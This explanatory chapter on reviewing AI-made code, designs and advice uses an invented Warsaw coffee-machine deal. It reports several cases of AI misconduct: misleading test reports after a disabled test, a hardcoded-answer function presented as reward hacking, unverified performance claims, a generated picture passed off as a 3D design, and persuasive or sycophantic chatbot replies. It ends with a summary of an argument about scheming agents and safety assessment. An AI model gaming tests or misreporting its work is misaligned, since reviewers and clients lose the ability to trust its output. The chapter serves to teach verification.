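Pull requests are a step towards software that people can use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the later steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because developers in the same year might be using AI without leaving a trace. The table shows the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

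| What they counted | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by human bottlenecks. Each stage combines what arrives from the previous one with human effort, such as reviewing a change or deciding what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human effort. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights shows how strong this effect is. The output of the stage is

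Y = (½ × X⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code that arrives and H is the human effort, both set to 1 before AI. The power of −3 follows from the elasticity, since 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If X rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, Y rises only to 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code could not raise it above 1.26.

The bottleneck could also lie with users. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps than before in most of the four app marketplaces they checked, but no rise in total use of new apps in their first three months. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, but the data can't show which. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, such as the director's ordering program.

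### How all of these findings can be true

The studies cover different people and different stages of a code change. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed the models' first attempts and could not ask for a second. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the changes came from employees who knew the product, could revise their work after comments, and would still be there if it broke. Many of the people who sent slop to open-source projects were strangers who opened one pull request and could then abandon it.

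Reversals can therefore be rare even when a large share of first attempts is rejected, provided that somebody improves or discards the bad ones before they are merged. A count of merged changes leaves out that work, but the complaints that Baltes and colleagues collected describe it, and it partly explains why the number of releases rises so much less than the amount of code.

The evidence also comes from different models. METR tested models from 2024 and 2025, while growth at He and colleagues' company was steepest in early 2026, and curl's reports improved within a few months. The share of AI code that is unusable has probably fallen since METR's study, but the amount of code has grown, so reviewers may still see as many bad changes as before. At He and colleagues' company, reverts per developer rose by an estimated factor of 1.4, even though reverts did not rise as a share of all pull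 requests.

Whether AI wrote the ordering program matters less to the director than whether someone who understands it has checked it. If her programmer has worked through several versions with an agent and tried each one, her position is similar to the company's. It is closer to that of METR's maintainers if he forwards the agent's first attempt because the tests pass.

### Reviewing a change

A reviewer who doubts that anyone has done this can check a change in four steps. The director could do the first two herself, since they only require using the program.

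| Step | What to do | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the problem | Make the fault happen in the old version | A fix for something that was never broken |
| 2. Try an unseen case | Use an input that neither the tests nor the description mentions | Code that works only on the tested examples |
| 3. Look for shortcuts | Read the changes to the tests and settings, then search for unfinished functions and hidden errors | Ticks that no longer mean anything |
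| 4. Break the code | Introduce a small error and run the tests again | Tests that pass whatever the code does |

The first step would have ruled out many of the false reports to curl. Raskin and colleagues also counted 46 pull requests that fixed faults that never occur in practice or added features nobody had discussed. If a change is supposed to make the program faster, the reviewer should time the old and new versions several times on the same task. Qi and colleagues describe an agent that claimed to have cut a calculation from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. The maintainers merged the change 1.1 hours after it arrived, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

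For the second step, random inputs are better than none. If a program gets 5% of orders wrong, 20 random orders have a 64% chance of including at least one that it gets wrong. Inputs at the edge of a rule, such as an order just below the quantity that earns a discount, usually expose more errors. The reviewer should also try something the program ought to refuse, such as an order for −3 machines or a request for another customer's prices.

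The third step starts with the tests, because a small change to them can make any code pass. Somebody may have deleted or skipped a test, or changed its expected answer to match the wrong result. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes an exercise in which an AI model worked with a simulated colleague. The project's log showed 12 tests passing and one failing. The colleague then added a file, described as "isolated diagnostics", that switched off the failing test, and the next run showed 12 passes. The model read the log twice but never opened the file. It told the team that 12 tests had passed with no failures and that it planned to merge.

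The report was literally true, but the switched-off test had been failing because of a real bug. Comparing the number of tests before and after would have shown that one of the 13 was missing. The settings that start the tests also need checking, because Raskin and colleagues found a pull request that removed them so that the project's automatic checks would pass.

In the code itself, the reviewer should look for placeholder functions, which have a sensible name but return a fixed value or contain only a note to finish them later. Swallowed errors are harder to spot. Suppose the ordering program fetches the exchange rate from a bank's website. If the website is down, the program should stop or warn the user. An agent may instead have written it to ignore the error and use a rate of 1, which would charge a Polish customer 1,000 złoty for a €1,000 machine. The tests would pass, and nobody would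 see an error message.

The fourth step, mutation testing, checks whether the tests catch errors. Software can automatically introduce hundreds of small errors into the code and count how many cause a test to fail. This would have exposed the agent in Ryan Greenblatt's example that wrote new functions but left the program using the old ones. Breaking a new function would not have caused any test to fail, because the program never ran it.

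A change can pass all four steps and still be hard to maintain, which was a common complaint from METR's maintainers. One check is to ask a programmer who did not write the code to make a small edit, such as raising a discount from 10% to 12%. If that requires editing only one line, the code is probably reasonably easy to maintain. If the same number appears in nine files, the next person to change the discount is likely to miss one.

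### A function that passes three tests with stored answers

Suppose the coffee company charges €1,000 a machine, with a 10% discount on orders of ten or more. The director's programmer asks an agent to write a function that calculates the price, and gives it three tests.

| Order | Correct price |
|---|---|
| 1 machine | €1,000 |
| 10 machines | €9,000 |
| 20 machines | €18,000 |

The agent returns this function, in the programming language Python, and reports that all three tests pass:

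```python
def order_price(machines):
    known = {1: 1000, 10: 9000, 20: 18000}
    return known.get(machines, 0)
```

The report is accurate, but the function looks up the order in a list of three stored answers instead of calculating anything, and it returns 0 for every other quantity. This is a simple form of the reward hacking that agents can learn in training. It is easy to see in three lines of code but much harder in a 5,000-line program that keeps the stored answers in a separate file.

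Trying an unseen case exposes it at once. Twelve machines should cost 12 × €1,000 × 0.9 = €10,800, and the function gives a price of €0. The programmer sends it back, and the agent writes a proper calculation:

```python
def order_price(machines):
    price = machines * 1000
    if machines >= 10:
        price = price * 0.9
    return price
```

This version passes the three tests and gives €10,800 for 12 machines. The programmer now deliberately adds one error at a time and runs the original tests after each.

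| Deliberate error | 1 machine | 10 machines | 20 machines | Does a test fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount of 20% instead of 10% | €1,000 | €8,000 | €16,000 | Yes |
| Discount starts at 11 machines | €1,000 | €10,000 | €18,000 | Yes |
| Discount starts at 5 machines | €1,000 | €9,000 | €18,000 | No |

The third error would cost the company money on every order of five to nine machines, and none of the tests would catch it. The function is correct today, but a later change by a person or an agent could introduce that error and still pass the tests. The programmer can catch it by adding a fourth test, which checks that an order of nine machines is priced at €9,000. If the discount starts too early, the price comes out as €8,100 and the test fails.

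## Checking images, designs and slides

The programmer could run the pricing function and compare its answer with the right price, but a picture can't be tested that way. Suppose the Warsaw distributor now wants a showroom for the coffee machines, and the director receives a floor plan, a realistic view of the interior and some slides for her board. She may be tempted to judge them by eye because she can take in each one in seconds.

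Looking at a birthday card is enough to check it, but an image with a practical use must also match something outside itself, and that match is most of its substance.

- A diagram must be true to what it depicts. If it shows water flowing from the cup to the tank, nobody can use it to repair the machine.
- A floor plan must describe rooms that a builder can fit into the space available.
- An interface mock-up, which is a drawing of a program's screens, must correspond to a program that could work. A screen that shows the distributor's live stock is no use if the distributor counts its stock once a month.
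- A chart must follow from its data.

### How image models miss these constraints

Many image models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into a picture step by step. Willison quotes the programmer Max Woolf, who explains that OpenAI's gpt-image-1 and Google's Nano Banana work more like chatbots, generating an image one small piece at a time. Nano Banana generates 1,290 pieces for each image.

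Either method produces a grid of coloured dots. In a generated floor plan, a wall is one patch of dots and the label "3.2 m" is another, and nothing in the file connects the number to the length of the wall. Much as a language model learns the layout of a market-entry plan, an image model can learn what floor plans usually look like without working out whether the rooms fit.

Failures in AI-generated images used to be obvious. In February 2024 the journal *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a review of research on sperm stem cells, with figures made by the image generator Midjourney. One showed a rat with impossibly large genitals and labels such as "testtomcels" and "dissilced". The journal retracted the article within days. The rat drew most of the ridicule, but a diagram of a signalling pathway was just as useless because readers could not trace which molecule acted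 on which. The publisher said that a reviewer had objected to the figures and that the authors had not responded.

Spelling has improved since then. In December 2025 Willison judged the leading models from OpenAI and Google usable for graphics with a lot of text, although an infographic about Willison's software still advertised plugins "inc uding chaps". In June 2026 a fast, cheap Google model misspelled "Forest Festival" in two different ways. In September, Willison gave ChatGPT Images 2.5 a line chart of OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents and asked it to add a raccoon scientist. The title, dates and axis labels remained intact, but a small shift in the line would be hard to notice, so anyone who needs the figures should use the original chart.

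Image models can also add things that nobody requested. One picture that Willison reproduces, from April 2026, shows a horse riding an astronaut who is riding a pelican on a bicycle. It also includes a road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS", which Willison checked and found was not in the prompt. The sign makes this picture funnier, but an unrequested door in a floor plan could cost money.

These are one person's informal trials, mostly with cartoon animals, so we can't use them to estimate an error rate for technical drawings. They do suggest that garbled lettering is becoming a less useful warning sign.

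### Drawings that leave something to inspect

A language model can also make a picture by writing code for it or operating design software. A common format is SVG, a text file that lists shapes and their positions. At one unit per centimetre, a room 3.2 metres wide and 6 metres deep could be written as `<rect width="320" height="600"/>`. If the label says 3.2 m but the file gives a width of 220, a person or a program can find the contradiction without measuring the picture.

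Willison asks each new language model to write an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle. In posts from November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra drew a good bicycle with the pelican's feet on the correct sides of the frame. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 drew a frame with an odd post at the front, and the bicycle did not look as if it would steer. The code specifies where the post is, so somebody could move or delete it, but only a reader who knows how a bicycle works would see that it is wrong.

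A three-dimensional model leaves even more to inspect. In September 2026 Willison had an image model generate a picture of a jewelled egg, then asked GPT-6 Astra to build the egg in Blender, a 3D design program. After about 18 minutes it had produced a file with 387 separate meshes, which a viewer can rotate or display as a wireframe. The original picture showed only one side of the egg, so a viewer could not check the back, which a designer would need in order to make the object.

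### Real freelance projects

The best evidence on whether AI can do this kind of work comes from the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, in fields including architecture, product design, animation, video and games. Each project has the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the work that a professional produced. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, although some cost more than $10,000.

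The agents received the brief and the files. Three people then compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The judges agreed 94.4% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. Acceptance criteria for a design therefore need to let someone judge the work as a whole.

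In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six of 240. The other five agents scored between 0.8% and 2.1%. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults found in roughly 400 evaluations into four groups, and one piece of work could have faults from several groups.

| Fault | Share of AI work affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings built from simple shapes |
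| Missing or incomplete parts | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
| Unusable files | 17.6% | Empty or corrupt files, or the wrong format |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house whose appearance changes from one view to the next |

A client could catch many of these faults in minutes by opening every file and comparing it with the brief. Some floor plans, for example, did not match the sketches the client supplied. The few successes included logos, advertisements and sound effects. This fits the idea of outside constraints, because a logo's success depends largely on how it looks, whereas a builder has to be able to follow a floor plan.

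Scores rose quickly in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the top score to July and reports it as 16.1%, a difference of less than one of the 240 projects. With so few projects, chance could move a score of 15.8% by nearly five points either way.

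Better models account for only part of the rise. The agents now had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional design, video and office programs. A second agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, up from the $30 limit described in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 may do better still.

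The benchmark is also strict, because it counts work as a failure if it is worse than a professional's, even if a client with a smaller budget would have found it useful as a draft. But it leaves out projects that require talking to the client, which makes it easier. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful as its scores on the benchmark improve, but warn that the tasks are so self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could do a whole job alone.

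### A bathroom that existed only as a picture

One project in the July update asked for a floor plan with dimensions, furniture layouts and realistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. Renders are pictures that software calculates from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator. Its 3D model was a malformed block without any surface materials. A client who looked only at the picture could have approved the bathroom without realizing that it had not been designed.

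An AI reviewer is likely to make the same mistake. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center adjusted it until its overall pass rate on four earlier models matched that of the human judges. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. According to the Center, a judge has to operate the design software competently to find such faults, and current agents are weak at that.

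How long a job would take a professional is a poor guide to how much checking it needs. On this benchmark, the agents were no less successful at jobs that had taken professionals longer. They could finish some digital art in minutes when a person would need hours, but they failed at some jobs that are quick for a person, such as transcribing music. The director should therefore check even a small drawing that a designer could have done quickly.

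### Five checks for a picture

The first three checks need only the pictures and the brief, so they should come first.

| Check | What to do | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read every label | Compare the labels with the brief, one at a time | A missing room, or the same name on two parts |
| 2. Trace every connection | Follow each pipe, arrow, corridor or button to its end | A pipe that stops at a wall, or a button that leads nowhere |
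| 3. Compare the views | Find the same object in each drawing and compare its size, number and position | Three windows in the render and two on the plan |
| 4. Open the source file | Select a wall, a shape or a chart | A flat image where there should be a model or data |
| 5. Recompute a value | Add up the dimensions, or work out where one point on a chart should be | Rooms that do not fit, or a bar of the wrong height |

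A reader can check a point on a chart by calculating from the data where it should be. Suppose the vertical axis runs from 0 to 800 machines and is 16 cm long, so 100 machines take up 2 cm. A bar for 550 machines should be 11 cm high. If it is 13 cm high, it shows 650. As with citations, the bars to check first are the ones the conclusion depends on, often the first and the last.

A slide's headline needs checking against the numbers in the chart below it. If the axis starts at 500 instead of 0, bars for 550 and 600 machines make sales appear to double, so the headline "Sales double" would look right even though sales rose by only 9%.

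Clicking on the chart usually shows whether there is data behind it. A chart built in the presentation software opens a small table of numbers, but a pasted or generated picture doesn't. A pasted chart may be fine, but the director should ask for the spreadsheet it came from. Either way, she has to trace the important numbers to their sources. She should also compare figures that appear on more than one slide, since a deck can give one budget in the summary and another in the appendix.

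### A floor plan that does not add up

In this invented example, the shop in Warsaw is 10.0 metres long inside. The brief is for a showroom, a storeroom and a training room side by side. The showroom needs a bar with six working coffee machines, and the training room needs a table for eight. The designer uses AI and sends a floor plan and a realistic view of the showroom. The plan's scale is 1:50, so 2 cm on paper represents one metre.

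The director's assistant reads the labels and finds all three rooms. He then traces the water pipe from the storeroom towards the bar and finds that it stops at the partition, so the machines would have no water. Next he compares the plan with the realistic view, which shows six machines on the bar. The bar on the plan is 2.4 metres long and each machine is half a metre wide, so only four would fit.

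Finally, he adds up the labelled widths and measures the drawing with a ruler.

| Part | Label | Width on paper | Width at 1:50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showroom | 5.4 m | 10.8 cm | 5.4 m |
| Storeroom | 2.2 m | 4.4 cm | 2.2 m |
| Training room | 3.2 m | 4.4 cm | 2.2 m |
| Two partitions | 0.2 m | 0.4 cm | 0.2 m |
| Total | 11.0 m | 20.0 cm | 10.0 m |

The labelled widths add up to a metre more than the shop's width. The rooms fit in the drawing only because it shows the training room a metre narrower than its labelled width.

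When the assistant opens the source file, he finds one flat image with the labels typed on top. In a plan drawn with architectural software, he could have selected the wall and read its length. The software normally calculates the label from the wall, although many programs let users type over it.

Changing the label to 2.2 m would make the plan consistent, but the room would still be too small. A table 1.2 metres wide needs about 0.9 metres on each side for chairs, so the room has to be about 3.0 metres wide. The designer would have to take at least 0.8 metres from the showroom or the storeroom, and the showroom also needs a longer bar. The director has to decide which room should shrink, or whether to train people somewhere else, before she asks a builder for a price.

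## Checking judgement when there is no answer key

The designer can redraw the floor plan, but the company needs a showroom only if it will do business in Warsaw. The distributor now wants a three-year contract to be the only seller of the company's machines in Poland. The manager sends a five-page memo, written with AI, that recommends signing. The director's assistant can look up every source and redo every sum, but she still won't know whether three years is too long.

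Much professional advice has no answer key. A lawyer's view on whether to settle a case, a doctor's diagnosis and a scientist's choice of what to study next all rest on facts that somebody can check, but the same facts may allow several conclusions. The right one may become clear only years later, or never. People often ask for advice because they know less about the subject than the adviser appears to.

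An answer can show bad judgement without containing a false statement. In one case from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work, Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. American homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax if they have lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly replied that either date would qualify, but it did not mention that Anna would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. Property sales often run late, so an experienced adviser would probably have warned her about the deadline.

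### Blind comparisons with professionals

One way to measure such work without an answer key is to ask experts which version they prefer. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other members of the same occupation read the request and its files, then ranked two or more finished pieces without being told which came from a person.

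| Published | Best model | Work judged at least as good as the professional's |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

The April figure comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), which also gives 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A 2026 conference poster by the original team, also titled *GDPval*, had put the top model at about 74%.

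More recent scores mostly compare models with each other. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) gives Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a larger gap between two ratings means the higher-rated side is more likely to win. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 led in late November with 1,866 points, on a scale that sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. By the usual Elo formula, Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with that model. Claude Opus 5, released in July, has 1,730 points, so models are still improving at these tasks, but the ratings don't show how often they would beat a professional.

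These results are the best evidence against a general distrust of AI work. The graders knew the job and spent an average of 109 minutes on each task, far longer than most managers spend on a memo. If they rate AI work at least as highly as a professional's 85% of the time, a director who rejects everything made with AI will often end up with worse work.

AI also outperforms people on tests with stricter marking, at least when the work is well defined. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), 12 junior accountants working without AI averaged about 37% on accounting tasks, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Models still fall short on less well-defined work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested them on regular tasks at Epoch, a research organisation, such as planning research projects, and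 applied the standards it expects of its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met about two-thirds of the requirements on average.

### What a win leaves open

A grader in GDPval judges a finished file. If an author guessed a figure and the guess looks reasonable, the file may win even though nobody checked the figure. The professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do each task, so a grader with 109 minutes could not have repeated most of the work. A grader also could not know whether a recommended strategy would succeed.

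Experts also disagree. Two graders gave the same verdict 71% of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues showed other experts the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's, the experts preferred it in 23% of the new ratings. One expert's opinion of the Warsaw memo would therefore be useful but far from conclusive.

Layout probably explains some of the graders' preferences. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and instructions mostly about layout raised its win rate by five percentage points. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* points out that models did better on slides, spreadsheets and PDFs than on plain text, and suggests that neat design may have swayed the graders. However, Patwardhan and colleagues note that the plain-text tasks tended to come from different occupations, which could also explain the gap.

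Asking separate questions about content and appearance reduces this problem. *BankerToolBench* (2026) had bankers compare pairs of AI-made documents and choose the better one on formatting, on accuracy and overall. The benchmark also scores each document against a checklist that gives most weight to technical correctness, as senior bankers had recommended. In one set of comparisons, the checklist scores matched the bankers' choices on accuracy much better than their choices on formatting. If the director asks a colleague to compare two strategies, she could ask which has the better reasons before asking which is the better document.

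GDPval also gives the model a precise request with all the context, but much of judgement is working out what the problem is. Patwardhan and colleagues tested this by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the task. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out what it needed. Anna's question is similar, because the important date was one she had not asked about.

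Finally, a win rate counts all losses equally. The experts who re-examined GPT-5's losses most often called the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. If GPT-5.5's losses had the same mix, about 4% of all its work would be unfit for use and one piece in 220 would be catastrophic. Its losses may well be milder than GPT-5's, but we can't tell from the win rate alone.

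Business use offers another test of a model's judgement, since companies can stop using a model whose advice fails them. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) links gains on GDPval to faster growth in business use. The link is weak. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 across 19 kinds of department. With so few departments, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 15% of the time. People may also use a model more because it is quick, whether or not its advice is sound.

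### Why review takes up most of the time

Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much time an expert saves by trying a model first, reviewing the result, and doing the task by hand if it isn't good enough. The average time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where

- M is the time the model takes
- R is the time the expert takes to review its work
- w is the probability that the work is good enough
- H is the time the task takes by hand.

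GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as a person, so M was about 4.5 minutes. With a win rate of 39%, the average time was

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes.

That is only 1.12 times as fast as doing the job by hand. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, made the expert slower.

If w rises to 84.9%, GPT-5.5's score with ties included, and the times stay the same, the average falls to about 175 minutes. That is 2.3 times as fast as working by hand, and review takes up more than 60% of it. As models improve, review therefore becomes most of the remaining time, and people have more reason to skip it. The calculation also leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge.

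### Four ways to test a judgement

The director doesn't have to review the whole memo at the same depth. She can start with a conversation and pay for more checking only if the answers or the size of the contract justify it. The costs in the table are rough guesses for a decision of this size.

| Method | Cost | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question the author | 15 minutes | Whether anyone compared the options | A well-understood plan that is wrong |
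| Ask the author to redo one step without AI | An hour | Whether the author understands the reasoning, and whether that step holds | Faults in the other steps |
| Get an independent answer to part of the question | Days, and perhaps €1,000 | Options and assumptions that the author overlooked | Mistakes that both advisers share |
| Wait for a prediction to come true | Months | Whether the judgement was any good | Luck |

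Two especially useful questions for the director to ask are which alternatives the manager rejected and what would change the recommendation. A manager who has compared the options might say that the distributor refused a one-year contract because it has to train its own repair staff. The director can confirm that fact about the deal with a phone call. A manager who only forwarded the memo is more likely to repeat that the distributor is "the best strategic fit".

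The answer to the second question can improve the decision itself. If the manager says that sales below 400 machines in the first year would be a reason to leave, the director can ask for a contract that lets her leave in that case. In the tax example, asking what would change the advice might well have brought up the deadline in August 2027.

The evidence that such questioning works is mostly indirect. Van Nuenen and colleagues' interviews suggest, tentatively, that workers want to be able to answer for what they send, so they may expect questions and prepare for them. The interviews don't show how often questions expose bad advice, or how often a nervous employee with a sound plan answers poorly. The director should treat a poor answer as a reason to look further, and a good one as evidence that the manager understands the plan, though the plan could still be a mistake.

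For the second check, she should pick a step that the conclusion depends on. She might ask the manager to work out on a whiteboard how many machines the distributor must sell each year for the company to break even. The audit of the earlier memo put the answer at 1,140. Then she can ask what happens if the distributor wants 35% of the price instead of 30%. The company would earn €50 a machine instead of €100, so the distributor would need to sell 2,280. A manager who understands the deal will see that giving up five percentage points doubles the target, but one who copied the original figure from a chatbot may not know how to start the calculation.

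Arithmetic is easier to redo than a judgement about whether the distributor is trustworthy. For that, the director needs an opinion from someone who hasn't seen the memo, because the options it presents would influence their answer. She can save money by asking only about the part she is least sure of. For example, a Warsaw lawyer could tell her how long such contracts usually last and how suppliers get out of them.

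Agreement between two advisers is reassuring only if they could have made different mistakes. If the lawyer asks the same chatbot as the manager and passes on the reply, the director doesn't get an independent second opinion. Disagreement is often more useful because it shows her which assumption to examine.

In the last method, she has the manager write down a prediction before she signs, such as "the distributor will order at least 60 machines by the end of March". She learns little about the manager's judgement from one result. Suppose a good adviser's predictions come true 80% of the time and a poor adviser's 50%, and she thinks the manager is equally likely to be either. After one correct prediction, the probability that the manager is a good adviser rises only to 62%. After five out of five, it is 91%. Few companies can wait for five results before making a decision, but a record of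 past predictions helps with the next decision.

### Why questioning the chatbot is not enough

The director could get answers more quickly by putting her questions to the chatbot. A neutral question can often get a model to report that it skipped a task, but a list of rejected alternatives proves little because a model can make one up on request.

Steven Randazzo and colleagues found that when consultants challenged a chatbot's answers, it responded with more persuasion. The risk is that a consultant trying to check an answer becomes more convinced of it without learning anything new about the problem.

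Models also have the opposite fault of agreeing too readily. *Appearing Productive in The Workplace* (2026), an essay from the blog No One's Happy, cites a study in Science which found leading models about 50% more agreeable than people, even when the user was wrong. If the director objects to a three-year contract, the chatbot may defend the contract at greater length or drop it at once, and neither reaction is good evidence about the contract. The essay advises against ever asking a model for confirmation, which is sensible for a judgement but goes too far for a factual question where the model can quote its source.

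The manager can tell the director things that the chatbot can't, such as what the prompt left out, who has met the distributor and which doubts nobody wrote down. The manager will also face the consequences if the contract goes badly, which is a reason to think harder about it.

She should ask in person or by phone, where follow-up questions make it harder to rely on pasted answers. The essay, by an engineer with more than 20 years' experience, describes a colleague whose replies in a work channel were plainly pasted from Claude. The engineer spent a while correcting basic errors before realising that the colleague was not really taking part in the discussion.

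### Work outside one's own field

Questioning matters most when the person who produced the work has no training in the subject. *Appearing Productive in The Workplace* separates beginners who use AI in their own field from people who use it to do another profession's work. It considers work outside one's field the greater risk, but argues that researchers have mostly studied the beginners. For example, it cites a study of customer-support agents in which AI raised novices' productivity by about a third and barely helped experts.

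A junior lawyer who drafts a contract with AI usually has a senior lawyer to read it. But if a sales manager drafts the same contract, there may be nobody in the department, including the manager's boss, who could recognise a bad clause.

The essay's main example is a careful, intelligent colleague who was not an engineer and spent two months building a data system with AI. He produced a lot of code and documentation but could not explain how any of it worked. According to the author, the structure of the data and the project's aims were wrong from the first day, and anyone with two years in the field would have seen it.

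In this case, people as senior as a vice-president did see it and objected. But the colleague fought back, and his managers liked the appearance of progress too much to stop him. The checking had worked, but the organisation ignored the result. This is one person's account of one workplace, so it can't show how common such projects are.

GDPval provides some evidence on the other side. If AI work often matches a professional's, a person outside the field can now send a much better legal memo or financial model than they could have written alone. But the professionals in that test still preferred the human version about one time in seven. They could spot those cases because they knew the job, while someone outside the field sends the weaker work as confidently as the rest.

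The essay recommends using AI only where you can verify exactly what it produces. This is good advice for a contract or a diagnosis, but it seems too strict for a small program that only its author will use, where a mistake wastes an afternoon. For anything in between, the person asking the questions should know the field. A director with no legal training can notice that the manager has no explanation, but may be fooled by a fluent one. An hour of a lawyer's time would solve that problem for the Warsaw contract.

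### Research that is sound but not worth doing

In research, there may be no expert who already knows the answer. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* describes a way of working in which a scientist supplies the question, the intuition and the criticism, while AI agents search the literature, write the code, analyse the data and draft the paper. The scientist remains responsible for quality control and for the result, but has done few of the steps that need checking.

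The article lists "polished mediocrity" among the dangers. A mediocre paper may contain no invented references or faulty experiments, yet answer a question that nobody needed to ask, or test an idea on the easiest data available. Peer reviewers can look up the references and rerun the code, but they have to judge whether the question was worth asking, and they often disagree.

The article also lists "verification asymmetry" as a technical limitation. For example, an early automated system, The AI Scientist, could produce a complete paper for less than $15, which would pay for very little of a reviewer's time. A later evaluation found that many of its experiments failed because of coding errors and that the surviving papers were of limited quality. Current agents are much better, but a paper with fewer obvious errors can take longer to judge.

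Delegating routine work to AI may also weaken scientists' judgement. The article points out that scientists develop their intuition partly by reading hundreds of papers and cleaning data. A researcher who has never struggled with messy data may not suspect a result that looks too clean. This worry is reasonable, but the article is a perspective piece and does not measure the effect. Scientists might instead develop better judgement if AI lets them see the results of ten projects in the time one used to take.

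### The argument about AI safety research

Mistakes of judgement would be most dangerous in research on whether AI itself is safe. Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems do what their developers intend. Some developers hope that AI agents will do more and more of this research, with each generation helping to make the next one safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that the plan could fail even if the agents are not trying to sabotage it. The paper comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, and its argument runs as follows:

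1. Before releasing a new agent, developers need an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the agent is not scheming. A scheming agent secretly pursues a goal of its own.
2. Making this estimate involves tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
3. Agents that learn from human judgement will therefore make errors on these tasks that people do not notice.
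4. These errors will be harder to find than the errors of human researchers.
5. In most fields, later results expose such mistakes. Here, a mistake could lead developers to release a dangerous agent before anyone finds it.
6. Agents must therefore perform these tasks reliably the first time, and nobody yet has a dependable way to train them to do so.

One of the two main tasks in the second step is deciding what a test shows. Developers can't safely put an agent in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they use substitutes, such as tests of its honesty, and have to judge how far the results apply elsewhere.

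The other task is combining evidence from tests that may share a weakness. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of new agents are scheming, and that three tests each miss a scheming agent 10% of the time but never flag a safe one. If an agent passes all three, the chance that it is scheming depends heavily on whether the tests miss scheming agents for the same reason.

| How the tests miss scheming agents | Chance that a scheming agent passes all three | Chance that an agent that passed is scheming |
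|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 0.025% |
| A tenth of each test's misses come from a shared blind spot | 1.1% | 0.27% |
| Always together | 10% | 2.4% |

The risk in the last row is about a hundred times that in the first, although every test result is accurate. A safety report could describe all three tests correctly and still be badly wrong about the danger.

For the fourth step, Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons:

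- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. One might name a file `scheming_test.py`, for example, and so reveal to the model under test that it is a test.
- Copies of the same model tend to share the same blind spots.
- Agents can produce more evidence than anyone can compare.
- Their arguments may eventually become too advanced for people to follow.

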